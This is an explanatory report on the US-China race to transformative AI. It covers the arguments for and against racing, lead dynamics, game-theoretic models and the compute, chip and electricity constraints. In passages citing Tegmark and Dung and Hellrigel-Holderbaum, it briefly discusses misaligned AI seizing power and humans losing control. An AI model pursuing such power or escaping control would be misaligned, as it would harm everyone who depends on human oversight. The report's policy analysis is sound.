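# Winning the race to transformative AI: national compute, talent and the effect of racing on safety

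## What it means to win a race to transformative AI

Since about 2024, a number of American strategists, company heads and public bodies have argued that the United States, alone or with its allies, should be the first to build transformative AI. Such AI could change the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. They nearly always see China as the rival. Their strategy is to build more computing capacity than anyone else and gather the best researchers, and so develop AI that is both transformative and aligned before the rival does. Aligned AI reliably does what its developers and users intend, even when it is very capable.

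No one has defined exactly when AI becomes "transformative". President Trump's preamble to his administration's 2025 AI plan, quoted in Carvao (2025), puts AI among the technologies with "the potential to reshape the global balance of power", which is about as close as official language comes to a definition. Other writers prefer the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people at essentially all mental work, and superintelligence, which means one that far surpasses them. Either would almost certainly count as transformative, and a less capable system might too.

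### Training a model

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The weights start out random. During training, chips in a data centre process an enormous amount of text. At each point the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer usually trains the model further by rewarding it for good answers or finished tasks.

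By 2024, developers had reached a scale of 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a model at that scale takes 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵. A developer with 16,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 65 days. With a quarter of the chips, it would need about 260 days.

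Compute means the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. A country with more of it can train bigger models, run finished models on a larger scale and try out more research ideas. Training produces a model's weights, and whoever has them can run the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (these are open-weight models), while others guard theirs closely.

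The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. A lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. If the best Chinese model next June will match the best American model this December, the American lead is six months. Compute affects the lead but does not determine it, because a follower with fewer chips may have better methods or may copy the leader's.

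### Where the strategy comes from

Governments have run similar races before. In the early 1980s Japan set aside large sums for its Fifth Generation computer project, and officials in Washington saw it as a challenge to American technological dominance, much as their predecessors had seen the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. The main response was *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan by the Pentagon's research arm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), to create a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" and apply it to defence problems. Within a few years Britain had joined the contest with its own programme, Alvey, and a group of American companies had formed a research consortium.

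DARPA paid for work on chip design, computer architecture and AI software at the same time. It also funded systems meant to win over the armed services. A review in Issues in Science and Technology of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme lists robotic vehicles for the Army, software to help the Navy manage battles, and an automated assistant for Air Force pilots. According to War on the Rocks, DARPA spent more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 before the programme collapsed. The programme came nowhere near general machine intelligence, but it did produce DART, a logistics planning tool that the US military used in the 1991 Gulf War. By one estimate, DART had by 1995 repaid everything DARPA had put into AI over the previous thirty years. Most of the return from this earlier race therefore came from uses found along the way. The goal itself was beyond the methods of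 the day, whereas those who want to race now think it is close.

The best-known case for winning the race came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. On 4 June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript arguing that AGI would arrive as soon as 2027. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he proposed that the United States and its democratic allies reach superintelligence first, with a healthy lead, and lock down the AI companies so that China cannot steal their algorithms or weights. They would then use part of that lead for safety work and for enforcing safety norms abroad. He credited better algorithms with at least half of AI progress, so researchers and secrecy matter as much in his plan as chips do. Kannegieter (2024) objected that the case for AGI's imminence, on which the urgency depends, rests on assumptions that need further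 scrutiny.

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a diplomatic form of the strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. He thought even a temporary advantage might be useful. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he again called for a democratic coalition with shared supply chains and tighter chip controls in a later essay. Anthropic has taken a similar position in a paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028.

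The idea reached Congress within weeks. In November, all 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, approved its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI and acquiring it. The commissioners wanted Congress to give the executive branch multiyear authority and money to contract with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted a "DX rating" for AI supplies, the highest grade in the system the Pentagon uses to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Two weeks later, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argued in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* for working with allies to secure a "democratic advantage" at the frontier.

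Racing became declared US policy on 23 July 2025, when the Trump administration released *America's AI Action Plan* under the title "Winning the Race". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described its focus as American supremacy over China. The plan has three parts: removing regulation that slows innovation, speeding up permits for data centres, chip factories and power, and exporting American AI to allies while tightening controls on what rivals can buy. One large difference from the Commission's proposal is that private companies do the building, with no central government project.

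### What would count as winning

These documents all use the language of a race but disagree on where it ends. The strictest standard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 coined "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The 2025 essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing typically avoid the term. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", to be used partly as a bargaining position. Aschenbrenner is closer to Bostrom, since he expects those with superintelligence to completely dominate those without it.

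For the Commission, winning means acquiring AGI. Its definition of AGI is hard to apply because it requires systems to be "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains and also to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much stricter standard. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page uses an economic test, stating that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards. A country could pass one of these tests and fail another, for example by training the first AGI while most of the world's businesses run on a rival's cheaper models.

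Every version also depends on the AI being aligned, which is the assumption critics challenge most. The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), where he called the entente a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark argues that both sides would lose massively as soon as either one built AGI, because researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. He thinks most alignment work so far has trained models not to say bad things, which is much easier than training them not to have bad goals, and he doubts that anyone will learn to control AGI in time if companies simply keep scaling.

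Tegmark notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that humans could lose control of transformative AI, but they expect to avoid it. They therefore disagree largely about whether the capability or the means of controlling it will come first. A reader who expects the capability to come first, as Tegmark does, has no reason to care who wins the race.

Alignment in this sense also doesn't guarantee good conduct, because an aligned system does what its owner intends, whoever the owner is. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes a dictator who no longer has to fear a coup or a revolt because the regime's robotic army and police are perfectly obedient. That dictator's AI would be aligned with its user. This is a large part of why advocates think it matters which country builds transformative AI first, and why they treat "safe" and "in the right hands" as separate conditions.

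### Who is racing, and at what

In the United States, private companies develop the leading models, mainly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The government controls exports, grants permits and buys their products. In China, companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build leading models, while Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them. The Chinese state funds and directs the wider effort.

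Neither the United States nor China has everything it needs at home. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory used with them. Gulf states provide money and electricity. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and SoftBank of Japan are partners with OpenAI and Oracle in Stargate, a venture that in 2025 projected $500 billion of investment in American AI infrastructure by 2029. Many of the researchers come from Britain, Canada, India and China.

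Companies and states are racing at the same time, and the two races are easy to confuse. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, while states compete for security and economic weight and have tools that no company has, such as export bans. Aschenbrenner uses an example from the race between companies when he warns against counting China out. OpenAI looked far ahead of Google when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, but a year and a half later Google was putting up a serious fight. The example shows that a large organisation can catch up quickly once it tries, but Google had no trouble buying chips or designing its own, and a Chinese company may have a great deal of trouble doing either.

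How much time a leader has also depends on whether the race is between companies or countries. In a made-up example, one American company leads, another is one month behind it, and the best Chinese company is eight months behind the leader, with all three moving at the same speed. If the leader stops for three months to work on safety, its American competitor passes it after one month, and the American lead over China shrinks only from eight months to seven. So a long national lead doesn't give any one company much time to spare unless something also holds back its domestic competitors.

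Building AI is also a different contest from using it. The White House plan calls for America to have the most powerful systems and to lead in applying them, because the applications create growth, jobs and scientific advances. Several of its headings concern adoption in factories, science, government and the military. A country that finishes a training run first must still compete over use, and that may go slowly. Even what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to wait for cells to grow and clinical trials to finish. He guesses that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology could fit into 5 to 10, which would still leave a follower years to catch up.

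How much the race to build AI matters therefore depends on how long a lead in building it lasts. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, in AI Frontiers, argues that such a lead will be short because China has become an aggressive fast follower, its frontier models tend to trail American ones by months, at a fraction of the cost, and neither country is likely to pull far ahead. If that is right, the country that puts AI to better use could gain more than the country that trained the best model.

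Tegmark would use policy to separate the two contests. He wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, controllable systems that serve specific goals, under national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could offer quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors already must.

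## Why being first is said to matter

Advocates of racing seldom set out their case step by step, but most versions of it have the same parts:

1. AI will soon do much of the research that improves AI.
2. Once it does, a small lead will grow into a large one.
3. A large lead will bring military power, economic power and the power to set rules for others.
4. It matters a great deal which country holds that power.
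5. The preferred side, usually the United States and its allies, should therefore be first.

The conclusion needs the further assumption that trying to be first doesn't do more harm than being first does good. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add the condition that a rival is racing or likely to start, since otherwise nobody needs to hurry.

### How a lead could grow

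Most AI research consists of experiments. A researcher has an idea for training models more efficiently, writes the code, runs it on some chips, and keeps the idea if the results improve. A company with more compute can run more experiments, so it finds better methods sooner and can train a more capable model on the same chips. Once models can write the code and choose the next experiment, the company can put thousands of copies of its best model to work on research. More compute then lets it run more of these AI researchers as well as more experiments. The AI researchers find improvements, the company uses these to train a better model, and that model does the next round of research.

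Models already do part of the work of AI research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that the abilities models need for this work are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, if recent trends hold, it may take less than a decade for AI agents to match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects. The paper also mentions economic models in which such automation compresses many years of progress into months. Some of the work, such as choosing which research questions are worth asking, will be hard to test because there are no known right answers to check against. Even so, the claim that AI will soon do much of AI research is probably the best-supported part of the case that being first matters.

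Whether the gap between two countries then grows is less clear and depends on what one measures. Suppose a follower travels the same path as the leader, six months behind, and the leader's progress becomes four times faster when it automates its research. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The lead is still six months, but the difference in capability is four times what it was, at least until the follower speeds up too. Being behind could therefore become more dangerous even if the lead in time never lengthens.

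Diminishing returns or a shortage of chips could stop the gap between the leader and its rivals from growing. If better methods double the rate at which models do research, but the next improvement of the same size needs three times as much research, it will take 50% longer than the last one, and progress will slow. Models doing AI research are also of little use without chips to run their experiments on, and new chip factories take years to build however clever the models are.

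The third is copying. A follower can train on the leader's outputs or steal its weights, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies will soon be able to keep out a determined state. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open-weight models usually catch up with the frontier within months. But that pattern mostly predates automated research, and a leader that gained more each month from its private models would have stronger reasons to keep them private.

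*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models when an early lead lasts. In the simplest part of the model, the technology gap between two blocs changes each year at a rate λ times its current size, so the gap grows if λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Sytsma tried values from −0.30 to 0.50. Over five years, a 22% technology lead becomes an elevenfold lead at λ = 0.50 and shrinks to less than 5% at λ = −0.30.

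The full model adds deployment, hardware and investment. Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with different assumptions, and in about half the runs (2,024) the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Research was self-reinforcing (λ was positive) in 1,942 of those runs. Since Sytsma drew λ evenly from its range, this implies that roughly three-quarters of the runs with self-reinforcing research ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the runs without it. The length of the initial lead mattered much less. When investment moved quickly, extending the lead from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, and the follower still caught up in about 20% of runs.

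These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. The top value of λ comes from assuming that only the leader automates its research, that this makes software progress four times faster, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after others copy its work, a fraction no one has measured. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and never escapes control. The model is still useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who expects λ to be negative has little reason to expect a head start of three months, or even two years, to bring lasting dominance.

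### From a lead to power

At most, a lead might be large enough for world domination, which Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels and suggest that a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Even with a 15-level lead, the country would have to take control without its rival stealing the model or attacking the data centres.

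AI well short of AGI already has military uses. Späth describes how the Pentagon's Maven system, which runs on Palantir's software and Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. In tests, a 20-person targeting team using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person team from the 2003 Iraq war. But the planners also needed satellite images and enough weapons to strike the targets. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, argues on similar grounds that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to find tasks where AGI was worth its cost, and it might sometimes fail.

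Nuclear weapons also limit the advantage of being first. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a military AGI would not protect a country from an adversary's nuclear arsenal so long as warheads are easier to hide than to find. Better AI could change that by locating submarines and mobile missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this would also endanger the leader, because a nuclear power that fears losing its arsenal may put it on hair-trigger alert.

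Economic power and rule-setting depend less on a single breakthrough. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, cites a remark by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who defined winning as having 80% of the world use American technology. Cheap models could win that share without being the best.

The claim critics dispute least is that it matters who holds the power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject racing, accept that a hostile state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat. But they point out that any group or individual in control of AGI could misuse it. An American victory would keep that power from the Chinese government, but it would not determine who in America controlled it.

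### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the case, and comes from a company in the race. It starts from the worry, shared by Aschenbrenner, that powerful AI could let authoritarian governments enforce their rule without relying on people. *2028* forecasts transformative AI by 2028 and describes two ways the competition might stand by then.

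In the first scenario, the United States has tightened export controls and made it harder for Chinese companies to copy American models. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. Most of the world relies on American AI, and the United States can negotiate with China from a position of strength, including over safety.

In the second scenario, Washington does not close the gaps. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has adopted AI faster across its economy and armed forces, and its cheap data centres and models are spreading through poorer countries.

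Anthropic gives an example of how even a short lead could matter. Its Mythos Preview model, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had patched the vulnerabilities. This is the paper's best evidence for the value of being first, and it requires only a few months' lead rather than a decisive advantage.

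Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning who builds the most capable models
- domestic adoption
- global distribution
- resilience, meaning who stays politically stable as AI changes the economy

Anthropic ranks intelligence highest because it expects capable models to drive adoption and sales. The second scenario, which Anthropic most wants to avoid, fits that ranking poorly. In it, American models are still ahead, but the balance of power shifts to China because China uses its slightly weaker models better.

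The paper also warns that the word "race" can give a "false impression that there is a finish line", and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. If that is right, a country has to keep investing every year to maintain a lead of 12 to 24 months. The argument for being first then depends largely on the claim that research advances speed up further research, because without that effect the lead would tend to shrink.

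Anthropic would gain commercially from all three of the policies it requests. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, action against copying protects its models from cheaper imitations, and government support for American AI exports would help it find customers. People in the industry have made similar arguments before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces some of the current language to a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and filled largely with industry insiders. In 2021 the commission warned of China's progress and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to look for support from people without a commercial interest in it.

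### Power through adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, however, argues from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries typically gain more from spreading a technology widely than from chasing ever-smaller improvements in its performance. In a Stimson Center article, *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) apply this to AI. They argue that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and offices, and that the gains go to whoever builds it into daily routines.

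Faster adoption could outweigh a lead in training. In a hypothetical example, country A trains a model one year before country B, but A's businesses need six years to put that level of AI to full use, while B's need four. B therefore reaches full use a year before A. A would need a lead of more than two years to reach full use first, which is longer than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead in adopting AI. It uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with another 27 under construction. In one survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The trust gap could well matter, since people who distrust a technology resist using it. The robots and ports are weaker evidence, because much of that automation uses little of the kind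 of AI the two countries are racing to build. They do show that China is good at adopting machinery, which makes it likely that it will be good at adopting AI.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese companies give away most of their leading models, and that these have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Anthropic replies that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than the best closed ones.

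According to a summary of an essay by the Harvard professor Graham Allison, in 虎嗅网's *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (2026), Chinese models process nearly two-thirds of the world's AI tokens at about 1% of the American price. If that price gap applied to all AI use, those two-thirds would bring in about 2% of the revenue. China would then be far ahead in adoption but earn far less of the money that funds the next generation of models.

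The strongest reply to Ding is that earlier technologies didn't improve themselves. Electricity had to spread through thousands of factories before it changed the balance of power, but AI research happens inside a few companies that adopt their own models immediately. If AI greatly speeds up that research, a leader could pull far ahead before wider adoption has much effect. Otherwise, Ding's pattern should hold. Sytsma's simulations support this view, since wide deployment very rarely produced a hundredfold gap without self-reinforcing research.

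The columnist Yin Xiansheng treats the choice as an investment decision in *美国下了一个“宇宙赌注”* ("America has placed a cosmic bet", 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). He writes that China follows a "portfolio strategy", spending less than a fifth of what America does on AI and spreading the money more widely. AI can help design a better warship but can't immediately build a shipyard, and a better material still needs minerals and processing plants. A country that invests in all of these gains less if AI succeeds spectacularly but loses less if it disappoints.

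In the translated essay, which Yin draws on, Allison writes that data centres account for half of all American business investment, and he warns that a failed bet on AI could damage the federal budget and defence spending as well as the stock market. But spreading investment across industries only protects a country if it can recover later from falling behind in one of them. If an early lead in AI became permanent, a country that had diversified would have strong industries such as shipbuilding but no way to catch up in AI. The country Yin describes also still puts AI among the top priorities of its five-year plan, so the difference is one of degree.

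### Would the winner be better off?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of the premises for the sake of argument, then ask whether racing benefits even the likely winner. They list five dangers: misaligned AI seizing power, people misusing aligned AI, a rival starting a war to avoid losing, rapid change breaking down institutions, and people gradually handing control to AI. Solving alignment removes only the first. They also argue that the research feedback makes winning less valuable. It might give one country a commanding lead, but such fast progress also makes it more likely that no human ends up in control.

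To show the effect on a government's choice, they score the possible outcomes for two countries. In their first version, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the score for both countries racing, because of the dangers, and the score for racing alone, because a decisive advantage may never come.

| What happens | Value to your country at first | After both changes |
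|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only yours races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the new numbers, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. The two philosophers acknowledge that it still does better by racing against a rival that races, scoring 1 instead of 0. So if the rival's choice were fixed, racing would never be the worse option. Their conclusion depends on a country's restraint making its rival less likely to race.

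The numbers in the table are meant only as a ranking, but they can be used to estimate how much less likely the rival must be to race for restraint to be worthwhile. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to race if your country does. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Holding back is worth 3 multiplied by the chance that the rival also holds back, so it beats racing only if that chance is above 40%. Restraint would therefore have to cut the likelihood of the rival racing from 90% to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and enforceable agreements could help achieve this. Anthropic expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety when America is well ahead.

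The calculation also changes if a shared race could end in human extinction, which the two philosophers note may be much worse than a rival's victory. The value of both countries racing would then fall below zero. But a rival racing alone could cause the same catastrophe, so the value of standing aside would fall too. The choice therefore depends on how much a second racer adds to the danger.

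## Building compute: from national investment to trained models

A country that wants more compute has to buy or make chips, install them in data centers, and supply enough electricity to run them. The slowest of these steps limits how fast compute can grow, and it differs between countries. In the United States, the slowest step is now usually supplying electricity, while in China it is getting chips.

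### Raising the money

Private companies pay for most of the world's AI compute. Five American companies could invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to their spending plans as reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. The total includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, but it still isn't far below the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence in a year.

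Public spending is small compared with private spending, even in China. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that China has put more than $150 billion into its AI supply chain since 2014, and added a package worth up to $47.5 billion in 2024. The total is about $200 billion over twelve years, slightly less than Amazon plans to spend in one year. The research group Epoch AI found that companies owned about 40% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The database covers only 10 to 20% of the world's total, but companies' share has almost certainly grown.

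Big technology companies used to pay for expansion out of their own income. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five, all but Microsoft, spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. Investors' worries about this spending and a weak forecast from Intel contributed to a loss of more than $1 trillion in the market value of Nasdaq 100 companies on 30 October. The economist Aleksandar Tomic warned that the tech companies' borrowing could make credit more expensive for other businesses, and that a tech slump could spread to the whole economy.

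A case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the next constraint on frontier compute. That may well be right for 2027, when several banks expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion. But American strategy depends on investors staying confident. The government can encourage them with tax breaks, loans and purchase contracts, but it couldn't easily replace $828 billion a year if they lost confidence.

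### Chips and memory

Bank of America estimates that chips and the servers that hold them make up about 80% of the upfront cost of a data centre. This equipment costs roughly the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour gives a country little advantage.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. To increase supply faster, chipmakers need more space on the most advanced production lines, nearly all of which are TSMC's, and more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

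Memory is an especially tight limit for China. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and the gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories produce more. But Nvidia's chips also do more computing per gigabyte of memory, an advantage that Epoch expects to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these figures put Nvidia's total computing output at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so the overall gap would only halve despite Huawei's progress on memory. Counting China's other chipmakers as well, Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the country's total production in 2026 at 1 to 2% of the American figure.

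A government can subsidise chip factories or buy shares in chipmakers, but a new factory takes years to produce anything. Export controls can work much faster because they limit who receives existing chips.

### Sites, permits and neighbours

A developer also needs land and permission to build on it, and the rules vary widely, even within one country. In Texas, OpenAI's Stargate project at Abilene received a permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and its first phase was running about sixteen months after construction began. In Indiana, Amazon started building a site for Anthropic while regulators were still working on the air-quality permits, and had nearly 500 megawatts running within eighteen months.

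Developers have kept up this speed by choosing friendly states, but those states may become less welcoming. Legislators have proposed bills to block new data centres in Virginia, which already has many, and in Georgia and Oklahoma, which have few rules against them. A March 2026 Gallup survey, quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, found that 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. The Pew Research Center found that the share who think data centres are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer.

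President Trump has taken the companies' side. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026), he said communities should oppose data centres only if they want to "end up being backwards and poor". His support may not help much with permits, since states, counties and towns make many of the decisions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest governments bargain instead, for example by offering faster approval to developers who pay for new power plants and grid upgrades. This at least addresses many opponents' worry about their electricity bills.

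### Waiting for electricity

The Carnegie paper's main argument is that time matters more than cost. Its authors modelled a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre over twelve years in ten countries. They estimated what the site would cost to build and run, what it would pay in tax and what its chips could earn in rent, then converted future income into today's value using a discount rate of about 6%. An American site comes out at roughly $10 billion. Various setbacks would reduce that value:

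| Setback | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| The site opens a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Companies can no longer deduct the full cost of equipment upfront | $61 million |

Delay is expensive because a full site of this size could earn nearly $200 million a month at first, and money already spent on construction earns nothing until the site is running. A company should therefore be willing to pay double the usual price for electricity if that lets it start a year sooner. When electricity is scarce, AI companies can afford to outbid almost any other customer on the same grid, and households may end up paying more.

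Demand affects the site's value even more than construction time does, so building quickly is a good investment only if customers keep paying. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If the effect is similar in the other direction, a 5% fall in revenue would lower the value by about $850 million, much more than a year's delay would.

The electricity grid is the usual cause of delay. In the United States, connecting a new power source took an average of five years in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers, which change the voltage so that power can travel long distances, now take more than two years to arrive. The country built an average of 700 miles of new transmission line a year between 2017 and 2021, about a third of the rate in the previous five years.

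Many developers get around this by generating their own power on site, usually from gas, which can let a data center open a year or more sooner. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) puts planned on-site gas capacity at 177 gigawatts, about a seventh of the American grid's generating capacity. Much of this capacity will probably be built late or not at all, because turbines are scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028. On-site power also costs more than grid power in most places and causes pollution. Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic alone could be responsible for 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028.

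Some rule changes could help without new equipment. Texas lets power plants connect before the surrounding lines are upgraded, and reduces their output when the lines would otherwise overload. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States. Data centres could also draw less power from the grid at busy times. The International Energy Agency estimates that if they could cut their demand on the grid 1% of the time, the United States and the EU would have room for about 110 gigawatts of new data centres. Grid operators could charge developers for a place in the queue, since many apply for connections they may never use. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of requests disappear when developers have to pay.

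### A one-gigawatt example

The largest data centres now use about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). In September 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts for computing equipment alone. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, it has as much computing capacity as 1,475,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

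Here are rough figures for a hypothetical American site that draws one gigawatt in total:

| Item | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 400,000 to 500,000 | Abilene ran about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts (Phillips-Robins and colleagues); cooling uses part of the gigawatt |
| Cost to build | $50 billion | Stargate's partners planned to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts |
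| Chips and other computing equipment | $40 billion of that | Bank of America's 80% share |
| Electricity per year | 8.8 terawatt-hours | One gigawatt for 8,760 hours |
| Share of US electricity | 0.2% | The US generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2023 (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) |
| Loss from a year's delay | $5.5 billion | Ten times the loss for a 100-megawatt site |

The site would use enough electricity for about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It would use 0.09% of China's electricity, about 0.5% of India's, and 1.1% of the Gulf states' combined total.

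Companies are building many sites at once, so their combined demand is well above a fifth of a percent. If the five American companies spent all $828 billion on sites like this one, they could build about 16, which would need 16 gigawatts. By one estimate, the American grid added only around 50 gigawatts of comparable steady capacity between 2000 and 2023. Not all the spending goes on new American data centres, so the real need is smaller, but the comparison helps explain why electricity has become the bottleneck.

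The site could train models at a scale that was impossible a few years ago. With 450,000 of the same chips, the 65-day training run described earlier would take a little over two days, if all the chips could work together as efficiently. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and some experts expect training runs to use millions by 2030.

### Dividing up the compute

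A data centre's owner may not be its only user. SpaceX owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and two other AI companies, Cursor and Reflection, also use them. Each developer has to divide its compute among serving customers, training new models, running experiments and working on safety. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data centre mostly trains models while its chips are new and mostly serves customers later.

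An owner who uses chips for safety research can't sell that computing time or use it to improve a model. By the Carnegie paper's figures, the one-gigawatt site could earn nearly $2 billion a month at first, so reserving 5% of it for safety would cost about $100 million a month in lost revenue. Cheaper compute would reduce that cost, but it would also make racing less expensive.

Governments have less influence here than at any earlier step. They can buy computing time or build public machines for researchers. They could also offer faster permits to developers who promise to devote a certain share of their compute to safety. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list conditions for fast approval, which cover clean energy, the grid and economic benefits but not safety.

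### The United States: clearing the way

The US government leaves most of the building to companies and tries to remove obstacles. *The Weakest Link*, from the American advocacy group ARI, explains how the 2025 AI Action Plan does this. The administration told agencies to exempt some data centres from lengthy environmental reviews and to admit more data centres to FAST-41, a programme that coordinates federal permits. It also told agencies to look for federal land and military bases with good access to power. These measures should help with federal permits, but data centres on federal land will still need turbines and transformers.

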